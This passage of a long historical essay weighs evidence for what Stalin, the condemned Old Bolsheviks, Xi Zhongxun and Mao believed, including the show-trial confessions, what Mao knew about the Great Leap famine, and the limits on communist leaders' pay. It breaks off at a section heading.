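Stalin kept thinking about the higher phase of communism. He worked on the unpublished party programmes of 1938 and 1939, and in *Economic Problems of Socialism in the USSR* (1952) he listed what the country would need before it could reach communism. The working day would have to fall to six hours and then five, and real wages would have to at least double. Under communism, he wrote, workers would be as well educated as managers, but some difference would remain because their working conditions would never be the same. This is reasonable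 evidence that he believed in a future of abundance without classes, but much weaker evidence that he wanted people in that future to be equal.

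## Why condemned Bolsheviks stayed loyal to the party

Stalin risked nothing by writing to his lieutenants as a Marxist. But many of the Old Bolsheviks he condemned still declared their loyalty to the party, some in their last letters, even though it had expelled and disgraced them.

The best-known condemned Bolsheviks appeared in three public trials in Moscow, the "show trials" of August 1936, January 1937 and March 1938. Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, who had led the party alongside Stalin in the early 1920s, were the chief defendants at the first. Georgy Pyatakov, who had helped run Soviet heavy industry, was the chief defendant at the second, and Nikolai Bukharin at the third. They confessed to conspiracies that never existed. Pyatakov told the court that he had flown from Berlin to Oslo in December 1935 to take instructions from Trotsky. Within days, Norwegian journalists established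 that no aircraft had landed at the airfield that month.

The condemned Bolsheviks had gone to prison or into exile under the tsar without giving up their politics. Observers abroad, puzzled by their confessions, suggested that the police had used drugs or hypnotism, or that Russians had a peculiar taste for repentance. The more serious explanations are loyalty to the party, or torture and threats. But a man may have signed a false confession for one reason and gone on praising the party for another.

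### Bukharin's letter to Stalin

The secret police arrested Bukharin in February 1937. On 10 December, as his trial approached, he wrote a letter meant only for Stalin. The historian Nicolas Werth later translated it into French as *Boukharine à Staline* (1937).

Bukharin gave his word of honour that he was innocent of the crimes he had admitted to his interrogators. He admitted smaller faults, such as keeping quiet about a meeting of his young followers because he felt sorry for them. But he promised not to retract his confession in public. He wrote that he had been obliged to confirm the charges because otherwise people would have thought he was refusing to lay down his arms.

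He then offered Stalin a justification for the purge, calling it a great and bold idea connected with the threat of war and a coming transition to democracy. He reasoned that it could hardly leave him out, since it covered the guilty, the doubtful and those who might become doubtful, and that it gave the leadership a complete guarantee of safety. He wrote that it would be petty to put his own miserable person on a level with interests of such importance to the world.

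The thought that Stalin might believe the charges tormented Bukharin. He could accept his fate if Stalin knew they were false and was using them for the good of the cause. But if Stalin thought they were true, then Bukharin's testimony was destroying other people for nothing, and he wanted to scream and beat his head against the wall. He had known Stalin since 1913 and still could not tell whether Stalin believed the charges.

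Bukharin also begged to die before the trial, or at least to take morphine instead of being shot, and to say goodbye to his wife and son. If Stalin would let him live, he offered to go to America, defend the trials and fight Trotsky "to the death", while the police held his wife hostage for six months. He also offered to spend 25 years in a labour camp instead, where he would set up a university, museums and a newspaper.

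Bukharin had good reason to flatter Stalin because he was asking him for so much, and the theory of the purge gave Stalin an honourable motive for killing him. Bukharin had made the same argument to Molotov and to Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, who might also have helped him. He was also in a terrible state, and described hallucinations in which Stalin's dead wife promised to speak up for him. But he gained little by telling Stalin that his own testimony might be an evil act, so his anguish about it was probably real.

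### Bukharin's final plea

Bukharin barely kept his promise in court. In his last plea on 12 March 1938, published in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Moscow Trials. The Case of Bukharin*, he accepted political responsibility for everything the alleged conspirators had done and said that a man deserved to be "shot ten times over" for such crimes. He then denied most of the particular crimes, including spying, taking part in the murders on the charge sheet, and planning to kill Lenin in 1918. He said he did not remember giving any instructions about sabotage.

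He also challenged the prosecution's reasoning. He said that members of a gang have to know one another, but he had first heard of one of his supposed accomplices when he read the indictment. Another, a doctor, did not know what a Menshevik was. The prosecutor had argued that Bukharin must have been involved in the murders because he knew about them, and Bukharin pointed out that this assumed what it was meant to prove. The case against him consisted almost entirely of confessions, and towards the end he called the confession of the accused "a medieval principle of jurisprudence".

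Time's *Russia* reported that Bukharin compared himself during the trial to a chief telephone operator who has to answer for all the wrong numbers. It added that the "secret programme" he confessed to was much the same as the one he had published in 1929. The American historian Stephen Cohen, whose account of the trial Marxistarkiv's *Bucharins sista brev och tal* reprints in Swedish, thought that Bukharin was deliberately exposing the case while appearing to plead guilty.

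Bukharin explained his repentance to the court. He said he had refused to testify for three months, then asked himself what he would be dying for and saw "an absolutely black vacuity". If he lived, he added, he would be cut off from everything that made up his life. He credited the Soviet Union with a moral victory over its kneeling opponents and called Stalin "the hope of the world".

Bukharin cannot have meant everything in his plea, because he repented of crimes that he had denied in his letter to Stalin three months earlier. The passage about emptiness is more believable. Under the tsar, a prisoner who held out could expect his comrades to honour him for it, but Bukharin's own comrades had locked him up. This is close to Arendt's explanation of why condemned communists could accept their sentences calmly. Bukharin did not stay calm for long, though. In *Bukharin's appeals for clemency,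 March 13 1938*, written the day after his plea, he begged to live as "a new, second" Bukharin under the name of Petrov. The authorities shot him two days later.

### Confession as a last service

The novelist Arthur Koestler, who had left the German Communist Party in 1938, popularized the idea that condemned Bolsheviks confessed out of loyalty in *Darkness at Noon* (1940). His hero, Rubashov, is an Old Bolshevik modelled partly on Bukharin. An interrogator persuades him that he can serve the party one last time by confessing to crimes he did not commit. Nobody beats Rubashov, but the interrogator keeps him awake for days under a bright lamp, so even in the novel he does not confess out of loyalty alone.

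In *Ritual of Liquidation* (1954), a study of the trial transcripts, Nathan Leites and Elsa Bernaut similarly argued that the defendants were describing their political disagreements as crimes. In Bolshevik thinking, a person who opposed the party helped its enemies whatever he intended, so he could call himself a traitor without having dealt with any foreign power. Bukharin said something very like this in court, telling the judges that anyone who abandoned Bolshevism ended up with the bandits of counter-revolution. But his letter shows that he still knew the difference between having opposed Stalin in 1928 and having committed the crimes in the indictment.

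In *Individual Truth and Party Truth* (2007), the introduction to his book *Intimate Enemies*, the historian Igal Halfin traces the confessions to the 1920s, when members of defeated opposition groups customarily wrote letters of recantation. A good letter explained how its author had fallen into error and come back to the truth. Both the party and the opposition thought that history allowed only one correct policy and that only the party could find it. Trotsky said in 1924 that "one cannot be right against the Party". On the day of his execution, Kamenev asked the state to spare his life if this was not "at odds with Lenin and Stalin's enterprise".

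Halfin's own material shows that Bolshevik doctrine did not oblige anyone to submit. Trotsky wrote in 1904 that a minority should say "to hell with such 'discipline'" if that discipline suppressed vital interests. In 1924 Kamenev told a heckler that opposition within the party was of course possible. Halfin also accepts that threats, and possibly torture, made Kamenev and Zinoviev confess. The custom of submission explains how the confessions were worded and why the public could believe them, but not why the men signed them. Halfin also cannot say who meant their confessions, because he thinks it futile to look for a true self behind the official language.

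Recanting had also been sensible. The party rarely killed its own members before the mid-1930s, and it readmitted many of those who apologised. Pyatakov renounced Trotsky in February 1928 and was soon running the state bank. By the end of 1936 apologies no longer worked. According to the *Extract from J.V. Stalin's presentation (Dec. 1936 CC Plenum)*, Stalin told Bukharin that the party had been wrong to believe Kamenev and Zinoviev when they renounced their mistakes in 1932.

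Pyatakov also made the most quoted statement of party loyalty. Shortly after he surrendered in 1928, he met Nikolai Valentinov, a former Menshevik, in Paris. Valentinov suggested that he had given in out of cowardice. Pyatakov replied that a true Bolshevik could drop his own beliefs and honestly agree with the party. In the version quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Yuri Piatakov*, he said that for the party's sake you must be ready to change all your convictions within a day and "force yourself to believe that white is black".

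These words come only from Valentinov's memoir, published in 1958, two decades after Pyatakov's death and after Koestler and Orwell had made the idea familiar. Even if Valentinov remembered accurately, Pyatakov was answering a charge of cowardice and had reason to make his surrender sound heroic. After his arrest in 1936, he did not live up to the principle of changing one's convictions in a day. According to the Russian writer Edvard Radzinsky, whom Spartacus Educational quotes, he resisted at first and agreed to play his part only after his former chief, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, urged him to do so in exchange for his life.

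### Torture, hostages and broken promises

The police arrested Pyatakov's wife before they arrested him. They sent Bukharin's wife to the camps while he was in prison, and their infant son grew up without either parent. Defendants also had some reason to hope for mercy if they cooperated, since two of the best-known men in Pyatakov's trial, Karl Radek and Grigory Sokolnikov, got ten years instead of a death sentence, though both died in prison in 1939.

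The public trials probably make loyal confession look more common than it was, because the organisers left out defendants who would not confess. Martemyan Ryutin, an Old Bolshevik who had circulated an attack on Stalin in 1932, refused to testify against himself, and a court sentenced him to death in a secret trial in January 1937.

One defendant, Nikolai Krestinsky, did rebel in public. A former party secretary and ambassador to Germany, he stood trial with Bukharin. He withdrew his confession on the first day and denied committing any crime, according to the transcript reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Bukharin and his Trial*. He said he had made false statements during the investigation because he thought a denial would never reach the party's leaders. Papers Past's *Russian Trial* reported from Moscow that he reversed his plea the next day, blaming his denial on a moment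 of false shame. A prison doctor testified in 1956 that guards had once brought him to her unconscious, with his back beaten raw.

If Krestinsky had thought of confessing as a duty to the party, he would not have retracted his confession in front of foreign diplomats and journalists. Coercion explains his behaviour much better, though he still seems to have trusted the leaders to listen.

Loyalty is easier to distinguish from confession in the case of Robert Eikhe, who had run the party in Western Siberia and sent many people to their deaths there before the police arrested him in 1938. *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'* (1956) quotes Eikhe's last letter to Stalin. Eikhe wrote that he had accused himself and others because he could not bear the torture, and that one interrogator had exploited his broken ribs, which had not healed properly. At his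 closed trial in February 1940, he repudiated everything he had signed, then told the court that he would die believing in the party's policy, as he had believed in it all his life.

Eikhe confessed under torture, but he was still loyal to the party when he withdrew the confession. However, Khrushchev chose this example, and a victim who had died loyal to the party suited his aim of condemning Stalin without discrediting the party.

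Nikolai Yezhov had directed the secret police during the Great Terror and knew how they obtained confessions. "Enemy of the People", a chapter of Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov's biography *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (2002), describes his end. After his arrest in April 1939, he too broke under torture and signed whatever his interrogators wanted. On the eve of his trial in 1940, his successor, Lavrenty Beria, promised to spare his life if he confessed sincerely. Yezhov told the judges that he would rather die than lie, and denied being a spy or a conspirator. He said he had purged 14,000 secret policemen and that his real guilt was having purged so few. He asked the judges to tell Stalin that he would die with Stalin's name on his lips.

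Yezhov's behavior at his trial is mixed evidence of conviction. He turned down a bargain and still praised Stalin, who was about to have him killed. But he also asked the court to look after his daughter and spare his nephews, not knowing that one was already dead, and insulting Stalin would not have helped them. In the fuller text of *Nikolai Ezhov's Concluding Statement at Trial February 3 1940*, he began by saying that complete honesty was his only chance of staying alive, so even the retraction may have been partly a bid for mercy. He appealed for a pardon as soon as he was sentenced, and guards had to drag him screaming to his execution.

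### Declarations that could not save anyone

Stalin could have spared any of these men, so what they wrote to other readers is better evidence of what they believed.

Before his arrest, Bukharin wrote a letter to future party leaders and had his wife, Anna Larina, memorize it. The letter could not have saved his life, and Stalin would have punished them both if he had seen it, because Bukharin called the secret police an infernal machine in it. Yet he still expected the party to continue toward communism, and he asked its future leaders to clear his name and readmit him. Larina had to remember the text through years of camps and exile, so the exact wording depends on her. Bukharin may also have thought that his family's future depended on the party's forgiveness. Even so, the letter is the best evidence that his loyalty was more than a plea for mercy.

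Bukharin wrote to Larina from prison in January 1938, but she received the letter 54 years later, according to The Moscow Times' *Bukharin's Letter From the Grave*. He told her that the great cause of the Soviet Union lived on and that personal fates were small beside it. But he relied on his jailers to deliver the letter, and must have assumed that they would read it.

In *Revolution on My Mind* (2006), the historian Jochen Hellbeck searched private diaries from the 1930s for evidence of sincere belief. One of his diarists, the playwright Alexander Afinogenov, lost his party membership in 1937 and expected to be arrested. He filled his diary with efforts to become a better communist and treated his expulsion as a chance to be reborn. Afinogenov knew that the police might seize the diary, and he may have written some entries for them. Hellbeck doubts that fear alone would make a man examine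 himself at such length, which seems right for people who were not yet in prison.

Most of these writings are about the party, its cause or Stalin. They seldom mention equality, so they are better evidence of loyalty to the party than of belief in the society it promised.

### Xi Zhongxun

The Chinese revolutionary Xi Zhongxun, father of China's leader Xi Jinping, survived his persecution, so historians can judge his loyalty from more than last words. Joseph Torigian tells his story in *The Party's Interests Come First* (2025), whose title comes from an inscription Mao wrote for Xi Zhongxun in 1943.

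Xi Zhongxun joined the party as a teenager in a Nationalist prison. In 1935 fellow communists arrested him during a purge in the north-west, and he believed they would have killed him if Mao had not arrived in time. He rose to be a vice-premier, but lost his post in 1962 after Mao's security specialist, Kang Sheng, accused him of using a historical novel to attack the party. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards paraded and abused him, and he spent years in isolation. One of his daughters killed herself. The party brought him back in 1978, and he went to work for it again as leader of Guangdong province.

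Torigian thinks suffering tied Xi more closely to the party. Chinese communists called hardship "forging" and admired people who endured it without complaint, so Xi could see what the party had done to him as proof of his devotion. He also knew how the party produced false confessions, because he had helped run a hunt for spies in 1943 in which schoolchildren confessed to working for the enemy.

Xi Zhongxun's loyalty after 1978 can be explained without much conviction, since the party restored his rank and his children's prospects. His decision to stay in 1935 is stronger evidence of belief. The communists were then a small, hunted force with little to offer a young man they had nearly killed, although they did promote him soon afterwards. He also stayed loyal while helping the party abandon much of what it had taught him. In Guangdong he pressed for foreign investment and freer trade, which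 Mao had regarded as a road back to capitalism.

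## What Mao believed about the harvests and knew about the famine

Xi Zhongxun could stay loyal to the party without trusting its statistics, but Mao's government used them to decide how much grain to take from the villages. This makes the Great Leap Forward a good test of what a communist ruler believed about the facts. In 1958 officials reported a harvest about twice the size of the real one. Over the next two years the government shipped grain out of provinces where people were starving. Historians disagree about whether Mao believed the reports and, if he did, when he stopped.

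### The yield race of 1958

In November 1957 Mao announced in Moscow that China would produce more steel than Britain within fifteen years. *Misjudgment and Persistence* (Wang, 2022) traces how he kept shortening the timetable. By May 1958 the party planned to pass Britain in seven years, by June Mao wanted to do it in two, and in September he called on the country to overtake the United States in seven. The party merged the collective farms into much larger "people's communes" and sent peasants to smelt steel. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that about 41 million workers left farming between 1957 and 1958.

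Newspapers called a record yield a "sputnik", after the Soviet satellite, and villages competed to report them. One cooperative whose plans Mao praised in April 1958 had been getting 150 jin (75 kilograms) of wheat per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare), or about 1.1 tonnes per hectare. On 8 June officials in Henan claimed 2,015 jin, and three weeks later officials in Hebei claimed 5,103. The record for rice went from 3,275 jin in July to 60,437 in early September. A county in Guangxi then claimed more than 130,000 jin, nearly 1,000 tonnes per hectare, after crowding together the plants from about sixty mu.

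Scientists and senior leaders who should have known better lent support to the inflated harvest claims. Qian Xuesen, who headed the Institute of Mechanics in Beijing, calculated from the available energy that a mu could produce about 8,000 jin of starch a year. When a commune secretary told Liu Shaoqi to expect 10,000 jin per mu, Liu asked whether the land could yield more. Chen Yi, a vice-premier, wrote that he had seen a million jin of sweet potatoes per mu. In August a manager in Shandong told Mao he was aiming for 40,000 jin on land that used to yield two or three hundred, and Mao praised him for thinking big.

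Officials who hoped for promotion passed such claims up to the next level. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with the figures that statisticians corrected after the famine. These are five of them:

| Province | Reported harvest (million tonnes) | Corrected harvest (million tonnes) | Over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5% |
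| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4% |
| Jiangxi | 10.0 | 6.6 | 50.9% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |

Mao knew that officials exaggerated. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, sent him an estimate that allowed for this. Tan put the national harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The corrected figure is 200 million. Even if Mao had trusted only the guaranteed minimum, he would have thought that China had nearly twice as much grain as it did.

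### How a light delivery became a ruinous one

In the mid-1950s the state usually took a little under 30 per cent of the harvest. Suppose that it took 60 million tonnes, which is 30 per cent of the corrected harvest for 1958:

| Harvest (million tonnes) | Share taken | Left over (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 425 (Tan's estimate for 1958) | 14% | 365 |
| 375 (Tan's worst case) | 16% | 315 |
| 200 (corrected figure for 1958) | 30% | 140 |
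| 170 (after a 15 per cent fall in 1959) | 35% | 110 |

An official who believed Tan could think he was asking the villages for a sixth of their grain and see no harm in asking for more. In 1959 the harvest fell by 15 per cent, but the state increased procurement by 14.5 per cent. On these round figures, the state would have taken 69 million of 170 million tonnes, or 40 per cent. Peasants also had to set aside seed and animal feed from what was left.

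The state sold some of this grain back to hungry villages, so their net loss was smaller. But the villages had little to spare even before the harvest fell. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) cites an estimate that the 1958 harvest could have provided an average of about 2,170 kilocalories per person per day.

One of the lower estimates of the famine's death toll, by Fan and colleagues, is about 16 million, with 4 million deaths in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. Garnaut, in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, reports that demographers who used the data China released in the early 1980s arrived at 27 to 30 million. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng favours 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. The estimates depend heavily on how many people would have died anyway. In a country of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate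 by one per thousand removes some 650,000 famine deaths a year. Ó Gráda thinks Dikötter's normal rate of ten per thousand is implausibly low. In 2013 a Chinese academic weekly published a mathematician's estimate of less than 2.5 million, but Garnaut points out that he ignored the censuses and fertility surveys.

### What Mao knew, and when

In the autumn of 1958 Mao and his colleagues worried about having too much grain. Mao proposed planting less of it to keep the soil fertile, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. This is the best evidence that he believed in the surplus. He could have praised the harvest as propaganda, but he wanted more grain for cities and exports, so he would not have cut the planting if he had known that grain was short.

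His colleagues seem to have believed in the surplus too. Around the end of 1958 Deng Xiaoping, then the party's general secretary, suggested that China could solve its export problem if everyone saved a few eggs, a pound of meat, a pound of oil and twelve jin (6 kg) of grain. Twelve jin each from 650 million people is 3.9 million tonnes, close to the 4.16 million tonnes of net grain exports in 1959. Deng was asking for a small sacrifice from people he thought had enough to eat.

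By then Mao also knew that some peasants were dying. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), by the political scientist Thomas Bernstein, traces how Mao's attitude changed. In late autumn 1958 he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had led to epidemics and starvation. He recognised that officials did this partly because they feared being labelled "rightists". He demanded that they stop, but would not accept that stopping meant giving up the Leap. He could still have believed in the great harvest, since brutal officials can let people starve even when there is plenty of grain.

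In February 1959 Mao was still willing to hear doubts. He said in *Speech At Conference Of Provincial And Municipal Committee Secretaries* (Mao, 1959) that some doubters meant well and that the party should analyse what they said. On 17 April he told Premier Zhou Enlai to send a document to the party leaders of fifteen provinces. Its title, which Mao chose himself, described the "big problem" of 25.17 million people there with nothing to eat. Wang concludes that Mao must have understood the famine by then.

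Mao certainly knew about serious hunger. But food was often short in spring, before the new wheat came in, and he may have expected the problem to pass. Some officials also told Beijing that it had passed. Fan and colleagues note that when a few local governments reported shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to find their own solutions. Several months later, the local governments replied that the problem was under control, although the famine was getting worse.

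In July the leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Mao had been planning to correct the excesses of the Leap. Then Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote him a long letter that criticised the Leap's radicalism and the false harvest reports but did not mention famine. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (Mao 1959), Mao told his colleagues that he had taken sleeping pills three times and still could not sleep, and he advised people who wanted to hear only good things to listen to bad ones. He then removed Peng and started a national campaign against "right opportunists".

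The campaign made it dangerous to tell Mao the truth just as the harvest was failing. On 30 August he circulated a cheerful report on grain from Guizhou province and mocked his critics for raising "chicken feathers and garlic skins", meaning trifles. Wang cites police figures showing that more than 2.5 million people in Guizhou, over one in seven, starved to death between 1959 and 1961.

In spring 1960 Mao again expressed concern about abnormal deaths, but Bernstein shows that he did not apply enough pressure to stop them. On 23 March he issued a directive against abuses by local officials. In it he also wrote that the national situation was excellent and that good people and good deeds surely made up more than nine tenths of it.

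At least a million people died in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders hid the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. O'Neill writes in *'Xinyang was not the only place'* that Beijing sent two investigators in February, who had counted 700,000 deaths by May. Mao learned about Xinyang only on 24 October, according to Fan and colleagues. If both dates are right, the news took five months to get from the investigators to him.

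Mao then sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. He still insisted in November that two thirds of the country was in excellent shape, and he blamed the disaster in Xinyang on landlords and counter-revolutionaries who he said had seized power there. In 1961 the government reversed its policy. It imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain, took less from the villages and began to send millions of workers back to the farms.

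### Inferring knowledge from grain shipments

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what Beijing knew from movements of grain, without relying on what anyone said. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send out. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages, and they could draw on local granaries without telling Beijing. If officials at each level helped when they knew people were hungry, these movements should show who knew.

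The study covers China's provinces from 1954 to 1966. The economists used four measures of the famine's severity: the fall in grain output, official death rates, the number of people in the 1990 census born in each year, and the deaths of small children that women reported in a 1988 survey. They tested whether harder-hit provinces sent out less grain, or sold more back to villages, than they had on average from 1955 to 1957. They allowed for population, the share of people living in towns, total procurement, rainfall and lasting differences between provinces.

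These are the estimates for each tonne by which a province's harvest fell short of its 1955 to 1957 average:

| Year | Grain sent out on Beijing's orders | Grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | 0.28 tonnes less | 0.22 tonnes more |
| 1956 (floods) | 0.29 tonnes less | 0.26 tonnes more |
| 1959 | no clear change | 0.15 tonnes more |
| 1960 | no clear change | 0.11 tonnes more |
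| 1961 | 0.12 tonnes less | 0.05 tonnes more |

When the economists used death rates instead of harvests, they found that in 1959 Beijing took more grain than usual from the provinces where more people were dying. They conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine by 1959, while Beijing was largely unaware of it until the end of 1960.

The argument about the provinces is convincing, because officials would hardly have risked punishment to release grain if they had thought their villages were well fed. The conclusion about Beijing depends on the assumption that Mao would have helped if he had known, which is the point in dispute. A government that knew everything and did not care would also have left its demands unchanged. The economists answer that Beijing had helped flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956, and that mass death among peasants threatened Mao's position, as the criticism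 he faced in 1962 showed. But flood relief, unlike relief of this famine, did not require Mao to admit that his programme had failed.

Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared offered a different explanation in 2015 that does not depend on what Mao believed. They argued that planners based quotas on past harvests and could not adjust them when output fell. Suppose one province grows 10 million tonnes of grain, needs 6 million and sends out 4 million, while another grows 6 million and needs all of it. Both then lose a fifth of their harvest. The first grows 8 million tonnes, still sends out 4 million, and keeps two thirds of what it needs. The second keeps 4.8 million, or four fifths of what it needs. People therefore starve more in the province that normally has more grain. This fits the surprisingly high death rates in provinces such as Sichuan and Anhui, which grew a lot of grain per person.

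Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas had not been rigid before. After the floods of 1954, for example, Beijing cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent the province 450,000 tonnes. Planners could adjust then, but in 1958, by the economists' own account, Beijing fixed each province's net deliveries on the basis of 1957 levels. That rule, rather than ignorance, may therefore explain some of Beijing's failure to adjust in 1959 and 1960. Fixed quotas do not explain why China planted less grain or exported more of it, so the false harvest reports must have mattered too.

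### "Let half of the people die"

In *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), Dikötter calls the explanation that leaders misjudged the harvest "largely a myth" that was at most partly true for the autumn of 1958. His best-known evidence comes from a secret meeting at the Jinjiang Hotel in Shanghai on 25 March 1959. He writes that Mao ordered the party to procure up to a third of all the grain, much more than ever before, and said, "It is better to let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill.

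The historian Zhou Xun published a longer version of the quotation in a collection of documents. In that version, Mao first says that sharing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap. O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, called the quotation "proof irrefutable" that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it. But Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, pointed out that most of the documents in the collection are only excerpts.

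The Wilson Center's *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959), a different record of the Shanghai talks from the Hebei archives, gives more context. It places similar words on 26 March, while Bo Yibo, a vice-premier, was reporting on industry. When Bo reached the question of which building projects to cancel, Deng said that the cuts had to be bloody to secure the year's plan. Mao complained that the planners were too soft, and said that spreading resources thinly would wreck the Leap. When nobody has enough to eat, he asked, does everyone die, or only half? He added that he would approve 1,078 projects if the country could finish them, but otherwise saw no point in starting so many.

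Anthony Garnaut argued in *Hard facts and half-truths* (2013) that the "people" in the remark were a metaphor for these projects, and that Mao wanted to starve some projects so that others could be finished. Dikötter replied that he had never heard of such a metaphor and that it would be a strange one to use during mass starvation. Bernstein took the remark as exaggeration, a habit of Mao's. In May 1958, for instance, he told a party congress that it would be best if half of humanity survived a nuclear war, and next best if a third did, and that this would not be bad if it finished off capitalism.

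The Hebei record strongly supports Garnaut. Mao was arguing for fewer projects, which would have reduced the pressure on the villages. The quotation is therefore poor evidence that he had decided to let peasants starve, although it shows how lightly he could talk about mass death.

The order to take a third of the grain is better evidence for Dikötter, but its meaning depends on how large Mao thought the harvest was. Taking a third of 375 million tonnes would have left the villages with 250 million, more than the entire real harvest. If he still believed Tan's figures in March, he could have given the order without expecting anyone to starve.

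### Whether Mao was deceived

Dikötter's case rests on more than one quotation. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, he writes that Mao received many reports about the countryside, some handwritten, and "knew about the horror" but demanded still more grain. He also describes how Zhou Enlai pressed the villages for grain to pay for foreign purchases. Other leaders openly accepted the deaths once the worst was over. In 1962 Li Jingquan, who ran Sichuan, said that the party had kept its backbone. He compared the Leap to the Long March, the communists' retreat of 1934 to 1935, in which most of those who set out were lost.

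Ó Gráda thinks Dikötter's own book supports a milder conclusion. In it, Mao is "visibly shaken" by the reports from Xinyang in October 1960, and Liu Shaoqi discovers the scale of the disaster only when he visits his home province in 1961. Mao's doctor also doubted that Mao really knew what was happening. Ó Gráda points out that China had no secret police as well informed as the Soviet one, so its leaders depended on the local officials who were hiding the famine. He accuses Mao of reckless miscalculation and "culpable ignorance", but not of knowingly starving millions.

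Yang Jisheng puts more of the blame on the political system. He was a journalist at the state news agency, and his foster father died in the famine. He spent more than a decade in provincial archives for his book *Tombstone* (2008), which a *Times Higher Education* review describes as a memorial to the dead and to the system that let them die. In Yang's account, the party's records contain desperate appeals, which Mao ignored, and leaders were responsible for their own ignorance because they had built a system that punished honest reports.

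Bernstein takes a position between ignorance and deliberate starvation. Mao had learned in late 1958 how much the Leap harmed the peasants, and should have known after Lushan that reviving it would do at least as much harm. He "wilfully ignored" this lesson for the sake of extreme ideological and economic goals. This account fits the dates best, because it is compatible with Mao's belief in the surplus in 1958 and explains why the hunger of 25 million people in April 1959 had so little influence on his policy in August.

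Accurate figures probably existed, and Mao could have asked for them. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, later recalled telling provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing wanted them. Mao had good reason to ask for them by the spring of 1959 at the latest. Instead he punished Peng for complaining about false reports, and then treated the favorable reports that followed as proof that Peng was wrong.

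In late 1960 Mao sent his bodyguards home to look at their villages, which he would not have needed to do if he had secretly been getting accurate figures. This is what we would expect from a ruler who had deceived himself. The top leadership's papers are still closed, so historians may yet find that he had a better source. In August 1962 he said that the party had taken too much in 1959 and 1960 because "there was not enough grain but we insisted that there was". He blamed this on the inexperience of "a considerable number of people".

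## How communist leaders lived

Members of Mao's staff recalled that he stopped eating meat for about seven months from the autumn of 1960, when he could no longer doubt that people were starving. Admirers of communist leaders tell many such stories and usually conclude that a man who could have been rich but lived plainly must have believed in something other than wealth.

Plain living is fairly good evidence that a leader wasn't greedy, but much weaker evidence that he believed in equality. He may have wanted power, which a man can want without caring what he eats or wears. A ruler who controls a whole state also has little reason to own anything, because he can use its houses, cars and doctors whenever he likes. And a communist leader who wanted a private fortune would have had trouble explaining it to his party, so he might have gone without one for that reason alone.

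Comfortable living doesn't prove that a leader was insincere either. A communist who agreed with Stalin that equality in personal life was absurd could eat well in a poor country without feeling like a hypocrite. How leaders treated the limits they had set for themselves is more useful evidence.

### The limit on pay

In *The State and Revolution*, Lenin promised that no official would earn more than an ordinary worker. Soon after taking power, he drafted a decree, *The Salaries of High-Ranking Office Employees and Officials*, to limit the pay of people's commissars, the Bolsheviks' ministers. In November 1917 the government adopted a limit of 500 roubles a month, plus 100 for each family member who could not work.

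In the spring of 1918, Lenin's office manager, Vladimir Bonch-Bruyevich, raised Lenin's salary from 500 to 800 roubles. Lenin asked him to justify this and got no answer. On 23 May 1918, in a letter published in 1933 as *To V. D. Bonch-Bruyevich*, Lenin called the rise illegal and gave Bonch-Bruyevich a "severe reprimand". He also severely reprimanded the official who had agreed to the rise.

The letter is decent evidence that Lenin took the rule seriously, since he could have quietly kept the money. But he gave up only 300 roubles a month, a smaller sacrifice than the power he would have lost by keeping his promise about the Constituent Assembly. The money was also losing value as prices rose fast, and the state already gave him rooms in the Kremlin and cars from the tsar's garage. From that autumn he could also use a confiscated mansion at Gorki, outside Moscow.

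A similar rule, the "party maximum", capped communists' pay even when non-party colleagues in the same job earned more. The dissident historian Roy Medvedev writes in *The Soviet opposition* that it mostly held until the end of the 1920s. He thinks Lenin was content for the highest official to earn five times as much as an average worker, which was already far from what his book had promised.

The limit also did not cover much of what officials received. Guzarov (2014), in *Salary of the Party Staff in Tomsk Gubernia Organization*, found that payment in goods protected party staff in Tomsk, a Siberian province, from inflation in the early 1920s, while the Central Committee was restricting local secretaries' cash pay.

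On 8 February 1932 the Politburo abolished the party maximum for communist engineers and managers. Stalin and Molotov signed the decree, which a blog translated as *On the rates for communist business executives and engineering and technical personnel* (2020). It put communist specialists on the same pay scale as their non-party colleagues. The maximum salary for factory directors was now 400 to 700 roubles a month, depending on the factory's size and importance, and a few outstanding people could earn 900. The average wage was then about 120 roubles. The decree also required officials to design taxes and rents so that they would not reduce the increase. It did not cover party secretaries, which may be why some historians date the end of the party maximum to 1934.

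The decree counts against the idea that Stalin's leadership wanted to practise equality before full communism arrived. It is little help in judging what they thought about the final goal, because Stalin had already argued that Marx expected unequal pay in the meantime, and the old rule oddly paid an engineer less for being a communist.

### Shops, parcels and envelopes

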